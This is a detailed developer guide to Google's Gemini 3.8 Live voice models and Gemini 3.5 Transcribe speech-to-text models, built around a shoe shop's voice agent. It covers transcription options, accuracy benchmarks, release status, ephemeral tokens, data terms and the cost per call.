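It makes sense to build on 3.8 Live first and move to Extended Thinking only if 3.8 Live fails on questions that matter. Questions about opening hours or the progress of an order need little reasoning. A customer who describes heel pain, a narrow foot and a trail race in three weeks gives the agent several things to weigh, and may be happy to wait ten seconds for a good recommendation. The extra reasoning also costs money, and the developer has to write new code to handle the status.

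Some questions that seem to need reasoning only need a calculation. The refund in the example is $110 minus $60, which a function in the shop's own software can calculate faster and correctly every time. The model then only has to recognise the question and read out the result, which 3.8 Live may do well enough.

Developers can also keep 3.8 Live for the conversation and give it a function that sends hard questions to a separate text model. This takes more work, but each question gets its own identifier, and the program can cancel the job or choose when the agent announces the answer. A shop that needs this control for only a few questions may prefer this setup to moving every call to Extended Thinking.

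## Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, which turns speech into text

Gemini 3.5 Transcribe writes down speech without answering the speaker, unlike the two Live models. It is for uses that need text, such as captions, dictation, call records or the first stage of a cascade.

Gemini 3.5 Transcribe comes as two models, gemini-3.5-transcribe for finished recordings and gemini-3.5-transcribe-live for live audio. According to Google's announcement of 26 August, *Intelligent transcription with Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, developers use the first through the Interactions API, which returns a finished result for each request, and the second through the Live API. On Google Cloud, both model codes end in "-preview". Only gemini-3.5-transcribe can label speakers or timestamp each word, so developers who need either have to wait until the recording is complete.

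### Transcripts from a conversation model

Gemini 3.8 Live replies in speech, with optional transcripts. The caller's and the agent's transcripts have separate settings, as they do for the related translation model described in Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*. In contrast, gemini-3.5-transcribe-live outputs only text. According to Google's *Live transcription with Gemini Live API*, a live agent can call functions and follow a system instruction, while live transcription accepts only audio but offers custom vocabulary and cleaned-up text.

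The shoe shop can use its agent's transcripts as a rough log of the calls the agent handles. Captions are harder because they have to appear while the person is still talking. A developer reported in *Gemini Live Flash 3.1 API*, a thread on Google's developer forum, that the older model's transcripts of the caller no longer arrive piece by piece. Developers would need to check whether 3.8 Live does the same before using it for captions. If the shop needs a careful record, it can save the audio and send it to gemini-3.5-transcribe after the call.

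Google's announcement also lists function calling among the features of Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, but so far only in the Gemini app for macOS.

### Transcribing a recording

To transcribe a customer's voicemail, the shop's program uploads the file, then sends a request with the model code, the file's address and the type of audio. Google's *Audio transcription* recommends uploading anything longer than a few seconds. Google accepts common formats such as WAV, MP3, FLAC and M4A. It also accepts A-law and mu-law, two encodings common in telephone systems, so the shop may not need to convert its call recordings. The model returns the transcript as plain text. By default, it detects the language and writes down every word.

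Google advertises more than 85 languages, counting regional varieties separately. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe* lists 86 entries covering 77 distinct languages, with four entries for English and three for Spanish. It marks only 29 entries, covering 23 languages, as supported and the other 57 as experimental. The experimental entries include Arabic, Czech, Hebrew, Indonesian, Thai and Latin American Spanish, while the Spanish of Spain and of the United States is supported.

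The model can follow a speaker who switches languages mid-sentence. Developers who know which language the audio is in can improve accuracy by giving its code. Google's sample code uses es-ES, the code for Spanish in Spain, which is missing from the language list in the same guide. Google Cloud lists it, so it probably works.

Custom vocabulary makes the model more likely to recognise particular words, such as brand names. A request can include up to 1,000 terms, but Google reports that results are usually best with 100 or fewer. It also advises leaving out everyday words, so a shoe shop could list "Goodyear welt" and "huarache" but not "heel". Google Cloud says the model follows the list more reliably when the request also gives the language.

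Diarization marks who said what in a recording by attaching a speaker label, such as spk_1 or spk_2, to each word. The labels don't identify anyone, so the program has to work out which speaker is the shop assistant, perhaps from the greeting. Google sets a maximum of eight speakers and calls the labelling of three or more experimental. In the announcement, however, Google also promises accurate labels for "up to three speakers", which leaves the status of three unclear. A phone call between two people is therefore the safest use, though Google Cloud marks the whole feature as experimental.

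Word-level timestamps give the start and end times of each word, for example "Hello" from 0.10 to 0.45 seconds. A program can use them to play the exact moment a customer agreed to a delivery date. Google warns that timestamps can make the transcript less accurate but doesn't say by how much, so it makes sense to turn them on only when needed.

### Verbatim and smart text

Both Transcribe models can write either verbatim text (the default) or smart text. Here is an invented sentence from the voicemail, with two invented transcripts that follow the pattern of Google's examples.

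| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Spoken | "Um, I want to return the, the black pair, no wait, the brown pair, on, uh, Friday at two." |
| Verbatim | "Um I want to return the the black pair no wait the brown pair on uh Friday at two." |
| Smart | "I want to return the brown pair on Friday at 2:00 PM." |

Smart mode removes hesitations and false starts, applies the speaker's corrections, and formats dates, numbers and lists. This suits dictation, because people who dictate a message want to send what they meant and can read the text before it goes out. Google already uses the model this way in Rambler, a dictation feature on Android.

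The smart version also changes "two" to "2:00 PM", although the customer never said "PM". Google's own example does the same, turning "Wednesday at two" into "Wednesday at 2:00 PM". Afternoon is a safe guess for a shoe shop, but in a hospital record "two" could easily mean 2:00 AM.

Smart text also leaves out what a speaker corrects, which can matter. If a witness says "He left at nine, no, ten," a lawyer may want to ask about the change, but smart text would show only "ten". If a doctor dictates "fifty, sorry, fifteen milligrams," the correct smart text is "fifteen milligrams". If the model kept the wrong number, the transcript would not show that the doctor had said two numbers. A verbatim transcript contains both, and a reader who is unsure can check the recording.

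Even verbatim text may not be completely literal, because Google lists number formatting (such as "$26M" for "twenty six million dollars") as a general feature of the model, not just of smart mode. Anyone who needs the exact words can test this with spoken amounts and dates.

### Options that conflict

Tech Dev Notes records that on 1 September Google added a note to its documentation that the API rejects requests combining custom vocabulary with diarization or word timestamps. Smart text doesn't work with diarization or timestamps either.

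| Option | Can go with | Cannot go with |
|---|---|---|
| Custom vocabulary | Smart text | Diarization, word timestamps |
| Diarization | Word timestamps | Custom vocabulary, smart text |
| Word timestamps | Diarization | Custom vocabulary, smart text |
| Smart text | Custom vocabulary | Diarization, word timestamps |

Google lists no conflict between custom vocabulary and smart text, though it doesn't explicitly say they work together. Developers can use a language code with any of the options.

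Developers who copied sample code in August may run into this restriction, because Google's guide at the time included an example that combined custom vocabulary with diarization and timestamps. Google Cloud's page also has an example that labels the speakers in a coffee order and supplies "oatmilk" and "oz" as custom vocabulary. Google Cloud may accept such requests, or the example may be out of date.

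The conflict is awkward for medical conversations, which need both correct drug names and a record of who said what. *Benchmarking Speech-to-Text Models for Long-Form Medical Dialogue*, a comparison of 42 models, reports that drug names were two to five times harder than other medical terms for nearly all of them. The models tested are older than Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, but a clinic would still have good reason to supply a list of drug names, and would then lose the speaker labels.

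One way around this is to send the recording twice, once with diarization and once with custom vocabulary, and match the two transcripts word by word. If a phone system records each side of a call on its own channel, the channel shows who is speaking, so the program can send each one separately with custom vocabulary. Without timestamps, it would have to cut each channel at the pauses and note the times itself to put the two sides back in order. Google describes neither method, and both require more requests.

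### Interim and final text in a stream

For live transcription, the program opens a Live API session, requests text output instead of audio, and streams audio in the same raw PCM format that the conversation models use. Google recommends chunks of about 100 milliseconds.

The server sends text in two fields. Interim text arrives while the person is still speaking, and the server may revise it. Final text replaces it and doesn't change afterwards. If a customer says "It's order four four one seven," the interim text might read "It's order for", then "It's order 441", before the final text reads "It's order 4417." The program can show interim text as a caption, but it should wait for the final text before looking up the order, because otherwise it might fetch order 441.

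Text becomes final when the speaker pauses or the turn ends. Either the server's voice activity detection or a signal from the program can mark that point. Google reports that final text arrives 70 percent faster than with Chirp 3, its previous transcription model, and attributes the measurement to the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

In smart mode, Google promises cleaned-up text only in the final field, so a caption could briefly show "I want to return the black pair" before changing to "I want to return the brown pair." This is fine for someone dictating a message but may confuse an audience.

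A stream can also fail without an error. In another forum thread, *Gemini-3.5-transcribe-live sessions stay connected but silently stop returning transcripts*, a developer described sessions that stayed open but stopped returning text until they were restarted. The developer's network tests showed no lost data. This is a single report, but a program can easily guard against the problem by opening a new session and resending the recent audio when it detects speech but receives no text for several seconds.

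### Length limits

The Gemini API accepts much longer recordings than Google Cloud does.

| Audio | Gemini API | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
| Recording with diarization or word timestamps | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Live stream | 10 minutes per session | 10 minutes per session |

The Gemini API can transcribe a 50-minute meeting to plain text in one request, but adding speaker labels takes two requests. Google Cloud requires four requests with or without labels. When a meeting is split, the person labelled spk_1 in one part may be labelled spk_2 in the next. If the parts overlap by a minute, the program can compare the labels on the shared words and rename them to match.

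Captioning an hour-long event takes at least six streaming sessions. The program should open each new session shortly before the old one reaches its limit, ideally during a pause, to avoid splitting a sentence between them.

### Word error rate

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate, or WER. A tester compares the model's transcript with one that a person has checked, and counts the wrong words (substitutions), the added words (insertions) and the missing words (deletions):

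WER = (substitutions + insertions + deletions) ÷ words actually spoken

Suppose the customer says "I want to return the brown pair on Friday" and the transcript reads "I want to return brown pears on this Friday." The model left out "the", changed "pair" to "pears" and added "this". That is three errors for nine spoken words, or a WER of 33 percent.

Google's announcement gives word error rates of 2.6 percent for recordings and 4.0 percent for streaming, and attributes both to Artificial Analysis. For ten minutes of speech containing 1,500 words, that would mean about 39 errors when transcribing a recording and 60 when streaming. The difference is to be expected, because a model that transcribes a whole recording can use later words to interpret earlier ones.

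Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text Benchmarking Methodology* describes a test on about eight hours of English:

| Speech | Amount | Share of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Requests of the kind people make to voice agents | 469 clips, about 250 minutes | 50% |
| Speeches in the European Parliament | 628 clips, about 119 minutes | 25% |
| Company earnings calls | 6 calls, about 115 minutes | 25% |

The firm keeps the voice-agent clips private, so developers are unlikely to have trained their models on them. Before counting errors, its software removes "um" and "uh" and matches different ways of writing the same thing, such as "twenty-five" and "25". For streaming, the firm plays the same audio to the model in real time, signals when each speaker stops, and scores the final text.

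These figures measure verbatim accuracy, so smart text would score badly even if every edit were right. In the voicemail example, the customer said 17 words, not counting "um" and "uh", and smart mode removed six of them. Those deletions alone would give a WER of 35 percent.

### How Google's results compare

Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Text AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* confirms the 2.6 percent error rate for recordings, but by late November twelve models had lower rates. The last column here gives the time each model would take to transcribe an hour of audio, calculated from the firm's speed measurements.

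| Model | WER for recordings | Time for one hour of audio |
|---|---|---|
| Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview (Alibaba) | 1.7% | 3 minutes |
| Scribe v3 (ElevenLabs) | 1.9% | 64 seconds |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 (Microsoft) | 2.0% | 11 seconds |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe (Google) | 2.6% | 35 seconds |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, high reasoning (Google) | 2.8% | 6.6 minutes |
| GPT Transcribe (OpenAI) | 3.3% | 57 seconds |
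| Chirp 3 (Google) | 4.3% | 2 minutes |

On this test, Gemini 3.5 Transcribe makes about 40 percent fewer errors than Chirp 3 and slightly fewer than a much slower general-purpose Gemini model. MAI-Transcribe-2 is both faster and more accurate than Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. Very small differences mean little because six earnings calls determine a quarter of each score.

The nearest comparison for streaming is from June, before Google's model came out. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave 3.6 percent for ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 Realtime, 3.7 percent for Cartesia's Ink-2, 5.1 percent for OpenAI's GPT Realtime Whisper and 6.7 percent for Deepgram's Nova-3. At 4.0 percent, Google's model would have come just behind the first two. Rivals may have improved since.

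Google also reports WERs of 5.04 percent for recordings and 5.50 percent for streaming on FLEURS, a test in which people read sentences aloud in many languages. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Transcribe-2 is the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model* (2026) reports 5.2 percent on the same test and ranks Microsoft's model first. These averages don't show which model is better, because Microsoft's covers 60 languages, while Google's covers "a set of top languages and locales" that the announcement doesn't name, and an average over fewer or easier languages would be lower. A shop whose customers speak Turkish or Hindi needs the error rate for that language, which neither average provides.

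Harder recordings produce much higher error rates. Superwhisper's *Gemini 3.5 Transcribe*, a results page from a company that makes a dictation app, reports an average WER of 8.2 percent for the model over eight sets of recordings. The rate was 4.6 percent on a set of Australian English and 10.7 percent on AMI, a collection of recorded meetings. Some of the gap may come from the tests. Artificial Analysis dropped a set of AMI recordings from its own benchmark in February because of problems with the reference transcripts. A mistake in a reference transcript counts as an error for a model that wrote the right word. The medical comparison also attributes an extra two to three percentage points in every model's WER to two bugs in a widely used program for preparing transcripts, which is more than the difference between Gemini 3.5 Transcribe and the leader of the table above.

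WER also doesn't measure whether a model matches each word to the right speaker. Artificial Analysis measures this separately, by dividing the number of words assigned to the wrong speaker or to no speaker by the total number of words scored. If 12 of 200 words are assigned to the wrong speaker and 4 to no speaker, the rate is 8 percent. A shop that wants speaker labels can run this calculation on a few of its own calls.

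WER also doesn't show which words are wrong. In "My order number is 4417 and I want a refund", a wrong digit in the order number counts as one wrong word, the same as writing "the refund" for "a refund", but only the wrong digit brings up another customer's order. Google DeepMind's *AI transcription* advertises precision with phone numbers, postal codes and order IDs but gives no separate error rate for them. A shop can measure this itself by transcribing a hundred calls in which customers read out an order number and counting how many of the numbers are completely correct.

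## Where the models are available and on what terms

Developers can access these models in three ways. Google AI Studio is a website where they can try a model before writing any code. The Gemini API lets them use a model in their own programs. The Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, formerly Vertex AI, offers Gemini models to Google Cloud's business customers under its own terms and has a separate page for trying them, called Agent Studio.

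A developer at the shoe shop might talk to Gemini 3.8 Live in AI Studio to hear how it pronounces the brand names, then build the agent on the Gemini API. If the shop keeps its order database on Google Cloud, the Agent Platform may suit it better. Moving between the Gemini API and the Agent Platform takes some work because they differ in model IDs, features and release dates.

### Release status

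| Model | Route | Model ID | Status | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Live | Gemini API | gemini-3.8-live | GA | 15 September 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | Agent Platform | gemini-3.8-live | GA | 24 September 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Gemini API | gemini-3.8-live-extended-thinking | GA | 15 September 2026 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Agent Platform | None listed | Not listed | None |
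| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, recordings | Gemini API | gemini-3.5-transcribe | GA | 26 August 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, recordings | Agent Platform | gemini-3.5-transcribe-preview | Preview | No date given |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, streaming | Gemini API | gemini-3.5-transcribe-live | GA | 26 August 2026 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, streaming | Agent Platform | gemini-3.5-transcribe-live-preview | Preview | No date given |

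Google's release notes for the Gemini API list the Live models as generally available, while some launch coverage described them as previews. Both can be right, because the Gemini API and Google Cloud's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform have separate release schedules. According to the *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, Gemini 3.8 Live became generally available to business customers nine days after its release in the Gemini API, so "preview" probably described its status on the business platform during those nine days.

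The same difference explains why streaming transcription has two labels. Google Cloud's *Gemini Live API overview* lists it as a preview, but developers on the Gemini API have had the generally available version since August.

Google DeepMind lists Extended Thinking as generally available, which is true of the Gemini API, but Google Cloud's table of Live models omits it. Google Cloud's message reference describes the status field that Extended Thinking relies on, so Google may be preparing to add the model there. A business that needs it now can use it through the Gemini API.

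Google Cloud and the Gemini API also differ in features. Google Cloud lists proactive audio and affective dialogue for 3.8 Live, while Google's guide to the Gemini API is unclear about whether that API supports them. Google Cloud also offers live avatars, animated figures that move in time with the speech, and lets a developer replicate a custom voice for a session. However, it lists only 24 supported languages for the Live API, compared with 97 on the Gemini API. A shop whose customers speak a less common language should test that language on the route it plans to use.

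### What GA and preview promise

A GA label marks a model as stable, whereas a preview may still change, and on Google Cloud preview products generally come as they are, with limited support. Neither label guarantees a long life, as Google's release notes show for other models:

| Model | What happened | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Google announced the shutdown on 26 February 2026 and carried it out on 9 March | 11 days' notice |
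| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google announced the shutdown on 18 February 2026 and carried it out on 1 June | About three and a half months' notice |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Google released it as GA on 13 August 2026 and deprecated it on 8 October | Eight weeks from release to deprecation |

Programs that used Gemini 3.7 Flash kept working because Google began sending their requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash automatically, but this also meant the model changed without any change to the developer's code. If Google did the same with a Live model, the shop's agent might start wording its refund answers differently or requesting functions at different moments. In December 2025, Google shut down two older Live models without naming a replacement in its release notes.

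The Agent Platform may give businesses more time. On 16 November, Google Cloud still listed Gemini 3.7 Flash as a supported model for delayed, discounted requests, more than a month after the Gemini API had begun rerouting requests for it. Google Cloud also publishes an earliest retirement date for some models, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image, whose date is about a year after its release.

By late November 2026, Google had released no newer conversation model for the Live API and had announced no shutdown date for the three models. Since 18 September, Google has limited the Gemini 2.5 models in the Gemini API to developers who had already used them, which makes it harder to use an older model instead. Google Cloud still recommends its Gemini 2.5 Live model alongside 3.8 Live.

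A developer can prepare for a model's replacement by keeping recorded test calls, including a refund, a corrected order number and an interruption. Running them on the new model before changing the model ID would reveal most differences that matter to customers.

### API keys and ephemeral tokens

To use the Gemini API, a program needs an API key, a long secret code that identifies the developer's project. Google charges the project for everything done with the key. When a customer phones a shop that uses the API, the audio goes first to the shop's server, which then connects to Google, so the key stays on the server.

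The risk arises when a customer's browser or phone app connects directly to Google. This can shorten the delay, but the app has to identify itself. Google's WebSocket sample for live transcription does this by putting the key in the connection's address, where anyone can read it with a browser's built-in tools. Someone who copied the key could run their own sessions at the shop's expense until the shop noticed and cancelled the key.

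An ephemeral token solves most of this problem. It is a temporary code that can replace the key for a limited time and purpose. The steps are as follows:

1. The customer opens the voice assistant on the shop's website, and the page asks the shop's server for a token.
2. The server checks the request, for instance by confirming that the customer has logged in.
3. The server asks Google for a token, using the API key.
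4. The server passes the token to the browser, which uses it to open a Live API session.

Google's example creates a token that works once, expires after 30 minutes, and fixes the model and the session's settings. For a shoe shop's voice agent, those settings would include the system instruction, so a customer couldn't replace it with their own and use the shop's account as a free general assistant.

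The second step matters as much as the token's limits, because if the server gives a token to anyone who asks, a stranger can request a new one each time the last one runs out. The server should limit how many tokens it issues to each customer.

With Google's example settings, an app that captions an hour-long event would need a new token for each of its six or more sessions. The developer could allow more uses per token, but a 30-minute token would still expire halfway through. For conversations, the developer should test whether a single-use token still works when the app resumes a session after the connection reaches its time limit.

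A direct connection also sends the model's function requests, such as one for a refund, to the customer's browser, which has to pass them to the shop. A customer with some technical skill could alter the refund amount or invent a request. The shop's server therefore has to check every refund against its own records, as with any other message from a browser.

### Rate and session limits

Google limits how many tokens a project can process per minute and how many Live API sessions it can keep open at once. The limits depend on the model and the project's usage tier, and developers can look up theirs in AI Studio.

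The limit on open sessions matters most for a phone line. The average number of simultaneous calls is the number of new calls per minute multiplied by the average call length in minutes. A shop that receives 120 five-minute calls an hour gets two new calls a minute, so it has ten open at a time on average. Calls come in bursts, so the shop might plan for twenty or more.

At 1,500 tokens per minute of audio, ten callers at once produce 15,000 tokens a minute, and the model's own speech adds more. If Google also recounts the earlier conversation at every turn, long calls will use up the token allowance much faster than short ones.

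A program can waste sessions without the developer noticing. If it opens a new transcription session shortly before the old one ends, it will briefly have two open. If it doesn't close the connection when a caller hangs up, the session may stay open until the server ends it.

Developers can also cap their spending. Google introduced caps for individual projects on 12 March 2026 and for whole billing accounts four days later. A cap limits the shop's charges if a faulty program opens sessions all night, but if Google stops serving a project that reaches its cap, the shop's agent could stop responding during a busy sale. The program needs a fallback, such as a recorded message or a transfer to staff, for this case and for any session the server rejects.

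On the Agent Platform, a standard pay-as-you-go customer's usage tier depends on their spending over 30 days. In September, Google Cloud added a fourth tier for customers who spend more than $50,000 in that period. It also sells reserved capacity, called Provisioned Throughput, for many Gemini models. Its announcement of Gemini 3.8 Live doesn't mention Provisioned Throughput, so a large call centre may want to ask whether it's available before committing to the model.

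### What partner platforms add

The Live API connects by WebSocket, which delivers data in order. If a piece goes missing, everything after it waits until the sender has sent it again. This works badly for speech on a weak connection. If a customer's signal drops for half a second in a lift, the agent receives no audio at first, and then the backlog arrives late.

WebRTC, the standard for live audio in browsers, usually sends speech as small independent packets. If one doesn't arrive in time, the receiving software covers the gap and carries on. The listener may miss part of a syllable, but the conversation doesn't fall behind.

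WebRTC also compresses the sound. The Live API's raw input takes 256 kilobits per second and its replies take 384. A WebRTC speech codec can carry clear speech at about 32 kilobits per second, which helps considerably on a crowded mobile network.

Google names Agora, Fishjam, LiveKit, Pipecat, Vercel and Vision Agents as platforms that work with the Live API and handle audio streaming for developers. With a WebRTC platform, the customer's phone sends audio to a server run by the platform or the developer, and that server opens the WebSocket to Google. The WebSocket then runs only between two data centres, where connections are much more reliable. The API key stays on the server, so the phone doesn't need a Google token, but it still has to identify itself to the platform.

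The Live API has no phone number, so ordinary phone calls need a telephony bridge to convert between the phone network and the API. Digital Matters' *Gemini 3.8 Live* (2026), an article about voice agents for membership organisations, shows this setup. Several partner platforms can provide the bridge.

Developers can use these platforms to split a larger agent into several specialized ones. In a sample design that combines LiveKit with Google Cloud's Agent Development Kit, published by Google Cloud, one agent greets the caller and then hands the conversation to a specialist, such as an agent for flights or one for hotels. A shoe shop could separate refunds from product advice in the same way, so that only the refund agent has access to the refund function.

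These services add another company to the call, with its own charges, outages and rules for handling recordings. A team building an assistant for office computers on a good network may not need such a service. For a team whose customers use mobile phones, building the same audio handling would probably cost more than paying a specialist.

### What Google may do with callers' speech

*Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026), Google DeepMind's model card for the Transcribe models, lists the Gemini API Additional Terms of Service for AI Studio and the Gemini API, and the Google Cloud Platform Terms of Service for the Agent Platform.

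Under the Gemini API's terms, Google may use content from the free tier, but not the paid tier, to improve its products. For a voice agent, that content includes the caller's voice and any name, address or order number they mention. The developer chooses the tier, and the caller can't tell which one is in use.

The shop should therefore test the free tier with staff reading out invented orders, and turn on billing before the first real customer calls. It should also keep real recordings out of free projects, because uploading a customer's voicemail, even as a test of Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, would give Google permission to use the message.

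Google promises not to use paid-tier data to improve its products, but it can still store that data. When a developer turns on session resumption, for example, Google must keep the conversation for at least the two hours in which a program can resume it. Transcripts may also be visible to others in the developer's company, because developers transcribe recordings through the Interactions API, and since July the AI Studio dashboard has shown logs of supported calls to that API. A clinic should check what those logs contain and who can open them.

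Some businesses also have to keep recordings within a particular region. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* lists seven regions in the United States and six in Europe for that older model. The list for 3.8 Live may differ, including in Europe.

Laws on recording calls vary from place to place, and they apply regardless of these terms. Where the law requires a caller's consent, the shop is responsible for obtaining it, even if Google never uses the recording.

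### Watermarks and forbidden uses

SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-generated content, marks audio with a pattern that people can't hear but software can detect. In *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live*, Google says that all audio from that model carries the watermark. Google has probably kept the practice for 3.8 Live, but its release notes for the new models don't mention it, so developers who depend on the watermark would need to confirm this.

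If someone circulates a recording in which the shop's agent appears to promise a full refund, software that detects the watermark could help establish whether a Google model produced the voice. It couldn't establish that the shop's agent was the one speaking. Phone lines narrow and compress sound, which might weaken the watermark, so a test of the software should use a recorded phone call rather than the original audio.

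Callers can't hear the audio watermark, so the agent still has to introduce itself as an AI if the shop wants them to know. The Transcribe models produce only text, so the watermark doesn't apply to them.

Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans uses such as scams and impersonating someone to deceive people. Both are risks with a fluent synthetic voice, especially on a platform that can replicate a particular person's voice. Google Cloud suggests using the Live API to create company representatives modelled on real employees or paid performers, but says the employees must have authorised this and the performers must have signed releases.

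One user's violation of Google's rules can affect everyone on the same project. In November, Google Cloud introduced labels that let a company attach an anonymous user ID to each request, so that Google can trace a violation to one person instead of acting against the whole project. The labels work with ordinary Gemini requests and with Veo, Google's video model, but the announcement doesn't include Live API sessions. A company that runs voice agents for many shops may want to give each shop its own project, so that abuse by one shop's callers doesn't cut off the others.

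### Safety tests

A model card is a developer's summary of how it built and tested a model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* lists one for the Gemini 3.8 audio models, which covers both Live models and two text-to-speech models and was updated on 24 September 2026. The Transcribe models have a separate card, published on the day they were released.

Google DeepMind describes automated tests of Transcribe during and after training, tests by specialist teams, and ethics and safety reviews before release. It also used red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The model card gives no scores for these evaluations and refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, on which Transcribe is based. Google DeepMind (2026) describes a similar process for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live.

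Google's Frontier Safety Framework sets capability levels at which a model could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping with a cyberattack. Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.7 Flash, its most generally capable models at the time, and neither reached any of these levels. It judged that the Transcribe models add no meaningful new capabilities of this kind and are therefore unlikely to reach the levels either.

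This reasoning is sound for a model that only transcribes speech. It would need more support for a voice agent, which talks to people and can trigger actions in other software, so the Transcribe result shouldn't be applied to the Live models.

The Transcribe card also warns of hallucinations and occasional slowness or timeouts. A hallucination in a transcript is text that nobody said, and it can be harder to spot than a misheard word because the invented sentence may read well. A shop that uses transcripts to settle disputes should keep the recordings, and a program could flag any passage where the transcript contains words but the audio is silent.

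A shop's everyday risks differ from those in the framework. A caller might talk the agent into an undeserved refund, or get another customer's address by giving the wrong order number. These risks depend on the shop's own functions and instructions, which Google can't test in advance. Before launch, a few staff could spend an afternoon trying to trick the agent, with the refund function connected to a test account.

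## What the models cost

Gemini 3.8 Live and Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking have the same per-token prices as Gemini 3.1 Flash Live had in August. The table lists Google's prices for the Gemini API as of October 2026, in US dollars per million tokens.

| Model | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Live | Audio $3.00, text $0.75, images and video $1.00 | Audio $12.00, text $4.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking | Audio $3.00, text $0.75, images and video $1.00 | Audio $12.00, text $4.50 |
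| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, recordings | Audio $2.00 | Text $12.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Transcribe, streaming | Audio $3.50 | Text $21.00 |

None of these rates is introductory. All four models also have a free tier, where Google may use the content to improve its products. Google offers half-price batch processing for many text models but lists no such rate for Transcribe, so developers who can wait a day for transcripts get no discount.

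Reasoning counts as text output on the Live models, at $4.50 per million tokens. The first 5,000 Google Search searches a month are free, and each further 1,000 cost $14. One question can trigger several searches. The price list marks search as supported on both September models, including 3.8 Live.

Business customers pay the same token prices for 3.8 Live, according to Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. Video for the live avatars costs $1.00 per million tokens, and each second of avatar speech uses 6,192 tokens. That comes to 37 cents a minute, about twenty times the price of the voice alone.

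Developers who prepay can start with $5 of credit. According to Tech Dev Notes, the API returns a "payment required" error when the balance runs out, so a shop with a live phone line should turn on automatic top-ups.

### From tokens to minutes

At 25 tokens per second, a minute of audio is 1,500 tokens. For the Live models, this gives:

- Caller's speech: 1,500 × $3.00 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.0045 per minute
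- Agent's speech: 1,500 × $12.00 ÷ 1,000,000 = $0.018 per minute

Google rounds the first figure up to $0.005, which overstates the cost by 11 percent, so it's better to budget from tokens.

Google gives a rate of 25 tokens per second of audio for both Transcribe models, and Google Cloud gives the same rate for the Live API. However, Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists Gemini 3.1 Flash Live at $0.35 per hour of incoming audio and $1.38 per hour of outgoing audio, which implies 32 tokens per second. Google's per-minute price for that model matches 25 tokens per second, so Artificial Analysis probably used an older rate. If 32 were correct, every audio cost below would be 28 percent higher.

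Google prices video at $0.002 a minute, or about 2,000 tokens. But Google Cloud counts 258 tokens per image, which at one image per second comes to 15,480 tokens a minute, or about $0.015. A lower image resolution might explain the difference. Developers can check the token counts in the server's usage reports.

### Paying again for the earlier conversation

On every turn, Google Cloud charges for all the tokens in the session's context window, including those from earlier turns. It defines a turn as one input from the user and the model's response to it. The price per minute doesn't include these repeated charges, which are the largest cost of a long call.

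Google's price list for the Gemini API doesn't include this rule. The model and its token prices are the same on both routes, so developers should assume that the rule applies to both until a bill shows otherwise.

Many text models reduce this cost by discounting cached input. Cached input for Gemini 3.8 Flash, for instance, costs a tenth of the normal price. Google Cloud lists no cached rate for 3.8 Live, so a caller's opening sentence costs the full price each time.

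### A ten-minute call

If a call to the shoe shop has ten turns, and the customer and the agent each speak for 30 seconds per turn, each side adds 750 tokens per turn. In the first turn, the shop pays for 750 tokens of audio input. In the second, it pays for the customer's new 750 tokens plus the 1,500 from the first turn, or 2,250. By the tenth turn, the input has reached 14,250 tokens. Over the whole call, the shop pays for 75,000 input tokens.

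| | If Google billed each second once | With earlier turns billed again |
|---|---|---|
| Audio input | 7,500 tokens, $0.0225 | 75,000 tokens, $0.225 |
| Audio output | 7,500 tokens, $0.09 | 7,500 tokens, $0.09 |
| Total | $0.11 | $0.32 |

This price is for Gemini 3.8 Live before any reasoning and assumes that the agent's own earlier speech counts as audio input. A system instruction and function descriptions totaling 1,000 tokens add three-quarters of a cent if they are billed ten times. Turning on transcripts for both sides adds slightly more than that, based on Google's estimate of 175 transcript tokens per minute.

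Thirty seconds is a long time to speak on the phone, and shorter turns make the call more expensive. For ten minutes of speech divided equally between the two sides, the audio input is 7,500 tokens multiplied by the number of turns. If the customer and the agent each speak for five seconds at a time, the same ten minutes takes 60 turns and 450,000 tokens of input, and the call costs $1.44.

A longer call also costs more per minute. At one turn per minute, a five-minute call costs 10 cents and a ten-minute call costs 32 cents. Ending a call as soon as the customer has an answer therefore saves more than the price per minute for each minute avoided.

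If a customer shows the agent a damaged shoe for one minute, the images could add 15,480 tokens to the session, about as many as the ten minutes of speech. By Google Cloud's count, the shop would pay another 1.5 cents for those images on every later turn.

### What compression saves

Context compression limits this cost. Google's example settings start compression at 25,000 tokens, however, so they would save nothing on the ten-minute call, whose record only reaches 15,000.

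A developer who wants to save money on ordinary calls has to choose a lower trigger. Suppose the server cuts the record to 3,000 tokens, or two minutes of audio, whenever it reaches 6,000:

| Ten-minute call | Without compression | With compression |
|---|---|---|
| 10 turns, 30 seconds per side | $0.32 | $0.21 |
| 20 turns, 15 seconds per side | $0.54 | $0.32 |
| 60 turns, 5 seconds per side | $1.44 | $0.79 |

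These figures assume compression happens between turns. The saving is a third or more, but the agent's context may hold only the last two minutes of conversation. Restoring the order number and any promises in a 50-token text note costs less than a hundredth of a cent per turn.

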